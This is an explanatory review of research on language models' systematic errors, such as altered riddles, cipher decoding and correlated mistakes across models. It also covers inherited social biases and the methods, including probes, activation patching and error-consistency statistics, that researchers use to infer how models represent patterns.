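# What language models' systematic errors and inherited biases show about how they represent patterns

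## Why a language model's mistakes might show what it has learned

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Very large ones run the chatbots of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A training procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its predictions are good, so no programmer writes the rules it follows, and even the people who ran the training have trouble working out what the numbers do. Researchers therefore often study models the way psychologists study people, by observing their behavior and especially their mistakes. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) lists the analysis of error patterns among the tools of cognitive psychology that can also be used on these models. The useful mistakes are systematic errors, which recur predictably across similar inputs rather than at random. They can help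 narrow down how a model works, whereas almost any inner workings could produce a right answer.

Researchers also use inherited social bias as evidence of what a model has learned. The term means a difference in how a model treats or describes social groups that matches a pattern in its training text. A model that repeatedly writes engineers as men may have learned an association that it will apply to people nobody has written about, or it may just be repeating common phrases.

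In an old riddle, a car crash injures a boy who was travelling with his father, and the surgeon refuses to operate because the patient is the surgeon's own son. The solution is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and people who miss this have usually assumed that surgeons are men. In a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in July 2025, Shelly Soffer and colleagues altered the riddle to state that the surgeon is the boy's father, which leaves nothing to solve. Some commercial models still answered that the surgeon must be the boy's mother, according to an account of the study by Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system where several of the researchers work. In May 2025, simonw (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, had tried a version with an "emphatically male" surgeon who is also the boy's father. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the boy must have two fathers.

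Models have improved a great deal since then, but they still make this kind of mistake. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, June 2026) reports a test of nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 30 riddles from the internet and an altered version of each. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday (his horse is called Sunday). In the altered version, he rides out on Monday. The models got 84.9% of the originals right, but only 50.7% of the altered versions. The surgeon riddle was not in the set, and the researchers ran every model without its extended-reasoning mode, so the figures may well understate how current products perform. Still, the mistake recurs across riddles and across companies. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) had reported much the same for eleven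 models on 25 logic puzzles and 149 variants of them. The models scored almost perfectly on the familiar puzzles, but confidently repeated remembered solutions that no longer fitted the variants.

### How a model comes to produce an answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2024) gives the example of "preposterous", which a model might read as "prepo", "ster" and "ous". The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

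Training usually has two stages. In pre-training, developers run the model over enormous amounts of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it assigns a higher probability to each token that actually came next. In post-training, they train it further on examples of good answers and on predictions of which answers people prefer, so that it follows instructions and behaves acceptably. Some effects of pre-training remain after post-training. Ku and colleagues review experiments in which models do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks such as counting, where likelihood ought to be irrelevant. Output probability is the probability the model assigns to a piece of text, regardless of the task. Presumably "mother" has a very high output probability after anything that looks like the surgeon riddle.

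But knowing what a model was trained to do does not tell us how it does it. A large table of word counts would predict text to some degree, and so would a system that keeps track of who is whose father. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that a single model contains mechanisms ranging from verbatim memory and crude rules of thumb to quite general principles, and that the sensible question is which of them it uses on a given task. At least four mechanisms could be at work when a model answers the surgeon riddle.

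### Four explanations of one wrong answer

The least interesting explanation is corpus copying, in which the model repeats wording or frequencies from its training text without applying any general rule. The riddle and its solution appear together on many web pages, so the model gives the same solution to an altered version that resembles them. If so, the error should be most common where the model has learned the original best, and it should fade when someone puts the same easy logic into unfamiliar words.

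Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of the words of each original riddle and asked it to complete the rest word for word. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation better, its odds of solving that riddle were 43% higher and its odds of solving the altered version were 24% lower. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) took a well-known puzzle about chameleons that change colour when they meet and edited two characters to make it trivial. They then moved the trivial version to a new setting, with football fans who switch teams. On 64 problems of this kind, all nine models did better in the new setting than on the trivialised original. Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 53% to 70%, but OpenAI's o3 rose only from 75% to 80%, a difference of about three problems. Some of the gain could come from clearer prose,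 since o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the first drafts of the new wordings. Still, the improvement across all nine models rules out the idea that they simply could not do the logic.

How well a model has memorized a riddle doesn't alone determine whether it will repeat the memorized answer when the riddle is altered. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each completed 43% of the original riddles almost word for word, but on the altered versions Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 30% and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 91%, by the study's statistical estimates.

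A mistake might show learned structure, meaning an internal rule, category or association that the model also applies to new cases. One possible rule is to look for a hidden assumption whenever a story asks how something is possible. Claude Sonnet 4's "two fathers" answer to the surgeon riddle fits this rule fairly well, because it accepts the surgeon's stated sex and still adds a twist. But two fathers would also solve the original riddle, so the answer could have come from the web. Fascendini and colleagues found that 90.8% of the errors on altered riddles involved a trick interpretation where a literal one would do. The same error on a riddle invented for the test would be decisive, because the model would have no original to remember. All 30 of their pairs are based on internet riddles, but there were a few originals that no model could complete from memory. Errors on the altered versions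 of those few would be stronger evidence than all the other errors.

Gender stereotypes may not explain this error, even though the riddle is about gender, because the wrong answer contradicts the stereotype. A model that strongly associated surgeons with men should answer the altered version easily, and a model with no such association could still fail by reciting the famous solution. Testing whether gender matters at all would require matched pairs, which are inputs that differ in only one feature. For example, the same altered riddle could be given with a surgeon and with a nurse, or with a father and with a mother. If the error rate doesn't change with the profession, the mistake has little to do with beliefs about surgeons.

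A shortcut is a superficial cue that predicted the right answer in training and fails when it no longer accompanies that answer. The closing question "How is this possible?" is an obvious candidate, because on the internet it nearly always follows a trick. Shortcuts are hard to distinguish from learned structure here, since "this question means a trick" is also a sort of rule. But if the question is a shortcut, it should work alone, so adding it to a plain story should produce trick answers and removing it from the altered riddle should eliminate them.

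If the models relied only on this shortcut, they would give trick answers equally often on both versions, because the researchers kept the form of each riddle constant. The models gave them on 82.7% of the originals and 49.7% of the twins, so content had some effect. The effect was large in Gemini 3.1 Pro, which dropped from about 98% to 3%, and much smaller in Claude Opus 4.6, which dropped from about 98% to 78%. Fascendini and colleagues have not yet isolated which features of the wording trigger the trick answers. They consider the objection that looking for a trick is rational when nearly every text of this form contains one, and reply that the model is still not checking whether this one does. Their reply seems right, but looking for a trick is still a good habit almost everywhere except in tests designed to defeat it.

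The last possibility is a measurement artefact, where the test's wording, answer order or scoring produces the apparent error. It is strange to ask how a father can call a boy his son, and a helpful reader may conclude that the person asking mistyped the famous riddle. A reader of the newsletter One Useful Thing made this assumption about another altered version, taking "can" for a misprint of "can't", before learning that o3 had made what looked like the same assumption. Ku and colleagues describe the general problem as a difference between competence and performance, meaning that a model may fail because of how a question is phrased or how the answer is evaluated, even if it has the underlying ability.

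If the models are correcting what they take to be a typo, they should stop once they know that the wording is deliberate. The little evidence on this goes against the typo theory. Anthropic's instructions to an earlier model, Claude 3.7, told it to quote every premise of a classic puzzle before answering, in case the puzzle was a new variant. In an informal trial of one model, simonw gave Claude Sonnet 4 the same instruction along with the riddle about the emphatically male surgeon, and it still needed several more prompts to answer correctly. In *The Riddle Riddle*, a hundred adults got 80.5% of the altered riddles right and 50.5% of the originals, the reverse of the models' pattern. This is weaker evidence against the typo theory than it looks, because the study excluded trials in which a participant already knew the riddle, and a person who has never met the original has no reason to suspect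 a typo.

The answer "he has two fathers" could be right, since a boy can have two fathers, though nothing in the riddle requires it. Fascendini and colleagues had the same problem and scored the answers twice, once accepting only the intended answer and once accepting any answer that logically works, such as a horse called Sunday that leaves on a Monday. The models did worse on the altered riddles under both methods.

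### Three things "represents" can mean

Researchers who ask which explanation is right soon start to talk about what the model "represents". A representation is a state inside the model that carries information about something and that later computation can use. People who write that a model represents X may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the model's behaviour varies with X, where X might be the fact that the surgeon in a riddle is the boy's father. Researchers can test this by changing "father" to "mother" in the text and checking whether the answer changes. If the model answers "mother" both times, its behaviour on this riddle does not vary with X. So much research relies on this test because it requires no access to the model's internals.

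Another claim is that X can be read from the model's activations, the numbers it computes at one layer while it processes an input. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from activations. A probe might well find "the surgeon is the father" in a model that goes on to answer "mother". In that case, the model encoded the fact but lost or overrode it before answering. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present. Beckmann and Queloz note that any system that compresses text efficiently will contain states that correlate with things in the world, whether or not those states function as concepts.

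To support the strongest claim, that the model's computation uses X, researchers have to intervene on its activations. In activation patching, they copy an activation from one run of the model into another to see whether the output changes. For example, they could take the activations from a plain sentence about a surgeon and his son, put them into the run that ends in "mother", and check whether the answer becomes "father". In steering, they add a chosen direction to the activations to shift the model's behaviour in a particular way.

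Beckmann and Queloz discuss an example from Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, who found a pattern in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet that appeared whenever the input concerned the Golden Gate Bridge, in many languages and even in pictures. The pattern reached its greatest strength only for that bridge, which is evidence that it does not represent bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the pattern can change what the model says, but it may have much less effect at its usual strength. A useful check is to switch the pattern off and see what the model can no longer do.

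### Why the explanation matters for social harm

The right way to fix a harmful pattern depends on which of the four explanations is correct. Soffer and colleagues also gave models a well-known case from medical ethics in which religious parents refuse a blood transfusion for their child, but changed it so that the parents had already agreed. Many models still recommended overriding the refusal, as Mount Sinai reports. Suppose a model harms a real group of people in the same way, by answering the familiar story about them and ignoring the facts it was given. If it is copying, the developers should change the data by removing or outnumbering the texts it repeats. If it relies on a shortcut, they should add training examples in which the cue does not go with the usual answer; Fascendini and colleagues propose this for riddles, though they have not tried it. An association that the model applies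 to new people may survive both measures and have to be found and altered inside the model, which is one reason researchers have begun to look inside models during audits of mortgage decisions. If the test produced the pattern, the developers should fix the test. Confusing a flawed test with a real bias either wastes money on retraining that protects nobody or leaves the bias to keep harming people.

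## What repeated and shared mistakes can show in principle

A mistake supports one account of a model's internals only if the mistake is more likely under that account than under its rivals. All four explanations of the surgeon riddle predict the answer "mother", so getting that answer a thousand times doesn't help us choose between them. Repetition is useful for ruling out random noise, but to tell the explanations apart we need cases where they predict different mistakes.

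Many arguments from error conclude that a model lacks an ability because it failed at something. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) illustrate the reasoning with a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but scores at chance on everyone else's. The tutor reasonably starts to suspect cheating or recycled questions. Similarly, a language model with a given ability should succeed at every type of task for which that ability is enough. If it fails at one, we should be less confident that it has the ability, because the ability no longer best explains its successes elsewhere. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this pattern of reasoning, but it works only if there is no equally good explanation of the failure on which the model still has the ability.

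### Competence and performance

Linguists have had terms for such explanations since the 1960s, when Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's competence (knowledge of the language) from performance (what the speaker does on a particular occasion). Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, restate the distinction without assuming that models know anything. In their version, performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Students can perform well on a test without competence if they cheat, or badly despite having it if they panic.

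Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance to models almost entirely in one direction. Researchers readily suspect that a model lacks an ability despite a good score, but rarely that it has the ability despite a bad one. They overlook auxiliary factors, which are causes of failure outside the competence being tested.

One such factor is an extra demand that the task makes. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model tracks verb agreement in English. The researcher can show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is better, or check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tried both methods and often got better results from the probabilities. Millière and Rathkopf consider the question a genuine demand because it lowers the score, and an auxiliary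 one because judging sentences is different from tracking grammar.

Unequal demands can also spoil a comparison between language models and people. In one study of sentences with clauses nested inside clauses, people did better than language models, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback and the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen added a few worked examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. It is hard to say whether the examples taught the models a new ability or revealed one they already had, and the same doubt applies to the people's practice.

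A model may also fail because it has too little computation available. If it has to answer immediately, it can carry out only a limited number of steps, but writing out intermediate steps lets it do more. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of Huginn-0125, an experimental model that can repeat an internal processing stage as many times as researchers allow before it produces a word. The model had to identify what "were too big" in a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in mason jars but had to get larger jars. After a few repetitions it preferred "jars", and after more it preferred the correct answer, "glow sticks". The model and the question stayed the same, so a tester who stopped early would have blamed a lack of common sense for an error caused by too little computation.

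The remaining factor on Millière and Rathkopf's list is interference from another mechanism. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where nine plus five is two. Partway through training, the network had formed a general method for these sums, but answers it had memorized earlier still interfered with its results on new sums. Its scores on new sums recovered only when further training removed the memorized answers. Similar interference may explain why the models Malek and colleagues tested did better on trivial logic problems once the problems no longer resembled a famous puzzle.

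### Probabilities against answers

A model's answers may sometimes hide a competence that it has. To measure such a competence, Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, suggest looking at the probabilities that the model assigns to text. For example, a researcher can give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probability of "are" with that of "is", then repeat the comparison with the same words inside a question about which word is most likely to come next. If the model could report its own probabilities perfectly, the two comparisons would agree.

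Hu and Levy found that models' prompted answers often didn't match the probabilities the models assigned to words. They ran four experiments on three small open models from Google's Flan-T5 series and three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. The tasks were to predict the last word of a sentence, to choose between a sensible ending and an absurd one (such as an archer releasing an arrow or an interview), and to judge grammar, either one sentence at a time or in pairs. The direct probabilities nearly always gave the best scores. The less a question resembled plain next-word prediction, the more the prompted answers differed from the probabilities. Hu and Levy conclude that a model that fails when prompted may still have learned the grammatical rule. For anyone who wants to distinguish competence from performance in language models, they propose measuring competence by the probabilities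 and performance by the prompted behaviour.

This works well for grammar, because two sentences can be identical except for the verb, and then nothing else affects the comparison.

The method probably does not extend to riddles. On the surgeon riddle, even a model that could work out "father" if it reasoned first would assign the famous answer a higher probability when measured directly. It is therefore better to treat probabilities as a second measurement than as a direct view of competence. The six models are also old and weak by current standards. Hu and Levy had to leave out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI did not give access to their token probabilities.

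### When an excuse is a fair one

If any failure can be attributed to performance, no failure is evidence about competence. The linguist Roni Katzir takes the strict view that when language models fail, "it is their competence that is at fault". As Hu and Levy understand him, a model's probabilities follow mechanically from its internal numbers and the text so far, and a model, unlike a tired speaker, gains nothing from more time. This is reasonable for a single prediction but wrong as a general rule, because models that write out their reasoning do gain from more time.

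Katzir's worry holds despite the mistake. The definition of competence mentions "ideal conditions", and anyone who can choose those conditions after seeing the result can declare any model competent at any task, for example by including a hint that gives away the answer.

A dispute about analogies offers a better case for blaming models' errors on something other than a lack of the tested ability. Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched or beat average people at letter puzzles, in which the solver sees one string of letters change into another and must change a new string the same way. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell repeated the test with a scrambled alphabet, found that the models' scores fell, and concluded that the models had no general competence at analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a scrambled alphabet requires the solver to count positions, which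 models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. People have to keep track of positions too, as Millière and Rathkopf note, but they can glance back at the alphabet.

Webb and colleagues' explanation is worth taking seriously because it could be proved wrong. If counting is the problem, a model with a reliable way to count should solve the scrambled puzzles. A model without one should also do badly at tasks that need the same counting but involve no analogy, and its wrong answers should be off by a letter or two. If a model still fails when the counting is done for it, Lewis and Mitchell were right.

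Millière and Rathkopf add a test based on the cause of the failure rather than the score. A failure is auxiliary if its cause lies in parts of the system that play no role in the model's successes. They argue that the most direct way to check this is to look inside the model.

Grzankowski and colleagues apply the same reasoning to letter-counting mistakes, which they attribute to tokens obscuring individual letters, and to familiar human errors. For example, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people say two, even if they know that the Ark was Noah's.

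Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", and early or smaller language models often gave the same reply. Nobody infers that these people don't know who built the Ark, because they name Noah when asked directly. The direct question tests whether they knew the fact and just missed the error. Researchers can run the same check on the surgeon riddle by separately asking the model how the surgeon is related to the boy.

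### Errors that come from the machinery

Some recurring errors are processing artefacts, which are real, repeatable patterns that arise from the interaction between a system and its input. They are not random noise, but they are not signs of a learned concept either. Examples outside language models include lens flare in a photograph and the Doppler effect, which makes a train's horn seem to drop in pitch as the train passes. A listener may think the horn has changed its note, but someone who understands the effect can use it to work out the train's speed. Unlike a measurement artefact, a processing artefact comes from how the system works and can appear in ordinary use.

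Engineers can alter a photograph of a panda so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-recognition network that recognized the original will label the altered version a gibbon. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network entirely on altered images with their seemingly wrong labels, and it then labeled ordinary photographs correctly. The features behind the mistakes therefore carried real information about the pictures. Those features might be facts about pandas that people cannot perceive, or by-products of how such networks process images, and the experiment does not show which.

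The Gibbs phenomenon is a tidier example from mathematics. If you approximate a signal that jumps suddenly by adding up smooth waves, the sum overshoots near the jump. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. You can reliably use the overshoot to locate the jump, though it is a poor guide to how high the signal goes.

The division of words into tokens is an obvious possible source of artefacts in language models. An error that depends on token boundaries could recur, and even extend to words the model has never seen, without involving anything the model has learned about what words mean. Generalization to new cases is therefore weaker evidence of a learned category than it first appears. One check is to give the same data to systems with different designs, since a pattern that appears in all of them is less likely to be an artefact of any one design.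 This check is hard to apply to large language models because most of them have much the same design.

### Systematic behaviour and systematic representations

Anyone who understands "the octopus ate the fish" also understands "the fish ate the octopus". Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn called this property systematicity in 1988, and argued that it exists because the mind represents the octopus, the fish and the eating as separate parts that it can rearrange. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, point out that most tests of neural networks check whether the network's behaviour is systematic, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn were making a claim about representations.

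Good performance on a test can have a simple cause. In psychology, some animals that seemed to grasp the relation "same or different" turned out to be responding to how varied a set of items was. In machine learning, a popular test called SCAN requires networks to turn commands such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice" into sequences of actions, but some researchers have argued that simple modelling tricks are enough to do well on it. Failure is just as ambiguous, since Vegner and colleagues note that a network may lack systematic representations, or may have them and lose their benefit at a later stage of processing. They conclude that researchers need to supplement behavioural tests by studying the network's internals. The same caution applies to social bias, since a system could treat two groups differently without storing a stereotype of either.

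Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, imagine a language with only four sentences, made from two names and one relation. A speaker could store all four in a list and behave perfectly systematically, but nothing about a list explains why it contains all four sentences and not three.

Mistakes can be more useful than successes for telling whether a system stores a list of sentences or builds them from shared parts. A list can lose one line and keep the rest, but a system that uses shared parts should not normally fail at one combination while handling all the others. An isolated gap is therefore some evidence for the list. Goodale and Mascarenhas looked for failures in a network that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had presented as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Lake and Baroni had trained it to pick up small artificial languages, in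 which nonsense words stand for coloured discs or for operations on them. Goodale and Mascarenhas found that it did poorly on rules only slightly different from those in its training, and behaved unsystematically even on many problems of the kind it had trained on. Its representations may still be better than its behaviour, but anyone who claims this now needs to find those representations in the network.

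### Measuring whether two systems make the same mistakes

Besides studying one system's mistakes, researchers compare the mistakes of two systems, on the theory that systems that work in similar ways should make similar mistakes. Comparing accuracy doesn't show whether they do, because two systems can both score 90% without missing any of the same questions. Counting how often they agree shows little more, because two accurate systems will agree on most questions by both being right.

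Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, deal with this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce. They count two systems as agreeing on an item if both are right or both are wrong. If the systems have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, the expected rate of agreement is

chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Error consistency is then a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

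κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two systems that are each 90% accurate would agree on 82% of items by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 91%, they exceed chance by 9 percentage points out of a possible 18, so κ is 0.5. This small difference in agreement reflects a much larger difference in shared mistakes. On a test of 1,000 items, each system makes 100 mistakes, and the two share 55 of them, compared with about 10 if they were independent. A κ of zero means no more overlap than chance, and a negative κ means that the systems tend to fail on different items.

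Geirhos and colleagues call similar errors a necessary but not sufficient condition for similar strategies. Their example is Quicksort and Mergesort, two programs that sort a list by different methods but always produce the same result, so their output doesn't show which one was used. Errors can also overlap because of the test items. A badly blurred photograph is hard for almost any method of recognizing objects, and if the answer key is wrong, two systems that both give the right answer will appear to make the same mistake. Similar errors are not always necessary, though, because two children who do long division the same way will make different mistakes if they have misremembered different parts of the times tables.

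Models can make the same mistakes because they use similar strategies or because they learned from the same data. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2020) compared 24 image networks that had learned from labelled images with eight that had learned mostly without labels. The two groups made errors on the same images as consistently as networks within either group did. Neither group made errors like people's, which were fairly consistent with each other (mean κ of 0.32). The researchers took the consistency between the two groups as a sign of highly similar strategies. It shows that labels were not the source of the shared errors, but the networks had also trained on the same standard collection of images, so the comparison cannot show whether the errors came from the strategies or the data. Language models raise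 the same problem on a much larger scale, because their developers all draw on the web.

### Language models that fail together

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, which is a stricter measure than κ. Across 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, the average was 42.3%, against 12.7% for random choice among the wrong options. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard, it was 60%, against one third by chance. When 20 models rated 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job, their departures from human ratings were also strongly correlated.

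Random choice is a weak baseline, though. Exam writers include wrong options that are meant to tempt, so two test-takers who don't know the answer will probably agree more often than if they had guessed at random. A faulty answer key would raise agreement further. It might also help explain why Kim and colleagues found more agreement between more accurate models, since errors in the key account for a larger share of a model's apparent errors when it makes fewer real ones.

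Some of the overlap is clearly related to how the models were made. In the Hugging Face data, after adjusting for accuracy and other factors, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, agreed on 99.87% of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two, but an undisclosed one seems more likely than coincidence. The main regression does not include training text as a factor. The same-company factor partly captures shared training text, but it also captures everything else a company's models have in common, so the study does not show how much of the agreement comes from shared training text.

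Shared errors have consequences whatever their source. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms, each of which used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been random and independent. The firms all had the same job description, so some of those applicants were presumably just unsuitable. But if one model wrongly ranks an applicant low, the next firm's model may repeat the mistake.

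Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked whether the overlap is already there in the activations or appears only in the answers. They gave 15 open models from five families, such as Llama and Qwen, true and false claims from five datasets. For each model they recorded the answer and also trained probes to read from the activations whether a claim was true. If two systems wrongly accept false claims at rates e₁ and e₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

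e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)).

When the two error rates are equal, ρ equals κ. The average correlation was 0.25 for the answers and 0.28 for the simpler of two kinds of probe. For two systems with 10% error rates, a correlation of 0.28 means that both are wrong on about 35 of every 1,000 false claims, compared with 10 if their errors were independent.

So at least some of the overlap is already present in the models' activations before they turn them into words. It also does not seem to come from bad answer keys. The correlation was 0.36 for the probes and 0.28 for the answers, both higher than average, on a dataset of simple curated statements with almost no labelling mistakes. As with any probe, the probe results do not show that the models use this information.

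Errors correlated more within a model family than across families, at 0.36 against 0.26 with the simpler probes and 0.42 against 0.35 with the other probes. When Gorbett and colleagues compared only models of similar size, the difference was no longer statistically reliable. Errors still overlapped considerably between models from different developers, and shared training text is an obvious possible cause. Gorbett and colleagues say that the models may share real misconceptions or a bias toward claims that sound familiar. Distinguishing these explanations would require models with the same design but different training text, or claims that are false in the same way but vary in how familiar they sound.

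### Failing where people fail

Training on web text could explain why models share some mistakes with people, even though people have not read most of the web, because people wrote it. A model could pick up a human habit of thought from their sentences and reproduce it by a process quite different from the one people use.

For *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave short everyday scenarios to 142 people and 46 models, 42 of them open. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader has to decide whether the soup gets warmer or colder. People and models both tend to miss that the soup is not on the stove. Across scenario types, people's accuracy correlated at 0.89 with the preferences of Google's gemma-4-12b. People averaged 71% and gemma-4-12b 61%. When a second group of people saw the same questions twice, those who missed a question the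 first time were about 3.8 times as likely to miss it again, so inattention alone doesn't explain their errors.

Small changes in content had a large effect on people's answers. With coffee on the table, 79% of people correctly said that it would get colder, but with stew on the table, fewer than 1% did. A result that extreme may reflect a problem with the question, since a reader who hears about a stew and then a stove may reasonably assume that the cook is about to heat the stew. Studdiford and Lupyan concede that their scenarios contain some ambiguity. Whatever the cause, models' responses varied with the content in a way moderately similar to people's.

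Studdiford and Lupyan tested the simplest version of the training-text explanation by controlling for how common the three-word sequences in each scenario were and how improbable the text was under the older model GPT-2. The match between models and people on individual items barely changed, which counts against simple word frequency as the explanation. The match could still come from an association between stews and stoves that models learned from people's writing.

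They then examined the models' attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Using activation patching, they identified heads that responded to content, such as whether a scenario was about a painting or a mountain, and heads that responded to an abstract relation, such as north or south. Switching off the content heads sharply reduced the match with human accuracy, while switching off the abstract heads reduced it less than switching off randomly chosen heads. This is much better evidence than the overlap alone because it identifies a cause of the overlap in the models. It cannot show that the same cause operates in people, because only the models were patched.

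The resemblance also weakens as models improve. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87%, well above people, and their answers matched people's less closely. However, *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) reports that, on puzzles about coloured grids, a classifier could distinguish human errors from weaker models' errors more easily than from stronger models' errors. The two results are compatible because a strong model may miss few of the questions that people miss but give more human-like wrong answers when it fails.

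When models and people find the same items difficult, this can also be evidence against memorization. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), a study of inference to likely explanations, reports a correlation of 0.67 between models' and people's accuracy on 160 items. It argues that models that had memorized the items would have answered nearly all of them correctly. This is a fair argument against memorization, but the correlation is weaker evidence that models and people reason similarly. People scored 48.7%, about what guessing would give, on the items that at least three quarters of the models failed, so some of those items may have been unclear.

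A more demanding approach is to predict which mistakes two systems will not share. Aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, causes people to misname pictures in characteristic ways. A patient may call a cat a dog, which is an error of meaning, or a mat, which is an error of sound. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) reports that a deliberately damaged model can reproduce an individual patient's pattern of error types. But a model could produce the right proportion of each error while failing on different pictures. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues therefore compared a damaged model with 88 patients on each of 175 pictures in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (2026).

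The model, LLaVA 1.6, takes in images and produces text. Yang and colleagues added random noise to its internal numbers, at many strengths and in each of its 40 layers, and collected about 37 million attempts to name pictures. LLaVA chooses among words but has no stage that assembles their sounds, so they predicted that its errors of meaning, but not its errors of sound, would fall on the same pictures as the patients' errors. They sorted responses into eight categories, including correct answers. Six categories matched the patients' responses across pictures, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.50. The two that did not match were real words that only sound like the target, at 0.11, and invented words unrelated to it, at 0.08.

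The mismatch makes the matches more convincing, because it would not obviously arise if the matches only reflected some pictures being harder than others. The division is not entirely clean, however, because invented words that resemble the target also matched, although they are errors of sound by definition. Yang and colleagues had made no firm prediction about them. When they damaged one layer at a time, the correlation for sound-alike words peaked at 0.27. They also tested four smaller models, whose overall accuracy correlated with the patients' at 0.21 to 0.27, about half the figure for LLaVA. Those tests did not establish whether the split between meaning and sound appears in other models.

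Word frequency in the training text could still explain much of the match. The pictures that patients found hardest included a stethoscope, a microscope and a pretzel, and LLaVA also did poorly on these. People rarely say or write these words, so a patient and a model could both lose them first because they had the least exposure to them. Comparing pictures whose names are equally common would show how much of the match remains.

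## Mistakes on tasks that have one right answer

Language models also make more mistakes when the correct answer is unusual text, even in tasks where this should make no difference, such as decoding a simple cipher. In a shift cipher, each letter moves forward a fixed number of places in the alphabet, so with a shift of one, "cat" becomes "dbu". Decoding means counting back the same number of places, which is no harder for gibberish than for an ordinary sentence. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 messages encoded with a shift of 13. It decoded 51% of them correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when the answer was a jumble of words.

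Pre-training shapes a language model to continue text in probable ways. A system shaped by one job often carries traces of it into another, as people get bad backs partly because their ancestors walked on four legs. McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted that a language model's mistakes would lean towards probable text, even when a task has only one right answer.

### Why a probable wrong answer can win

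Bayes' rule makes the argument more exact. A model that predicts text favours outputs that are probable given the input, and

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor on the right is how likely the coded message would be if this output were the answer. The second, the prior, is how probable the output is as a piece of text, before considering the message.

One of the coded sentences contained the odd name "Annathon", and GPT-4 wrote "Annabeth". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model has narrowed the name down to these two. The correct name fits the coded letters better, by 0.6 to 0.4, but has a prior of only 0.1 against 0.9. Multiplying gives 0.06 for "Annathon" and 0.36 for "Annabeth", so the wrong name wins with 0.36/0.42, or about 86% of the probability. (In the same sentence GPT-4 turned "Copyright" into "Prophetic", which is harder to blame on the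 prior.)

If the model could decode perfectly, "Annabeth" would have a fit of zero, and no prior could make it the likely answer. The effect therefore requires both some uncertainty about the decoding and a preference for probable text, and it should shrink as models get better at the task.

Copying from the training data could explain part of the cipher result. People on puzzle forums use the 13-place shift to hide spoilers, so GPT-4 had probably seen the encoded forms of many common words. But the effect also appeared in a task for which the web has much less text to copy. When GPT-4 had to reverse a list of words, it got 97% right if the result was a probable sentence and 53% if it was not.

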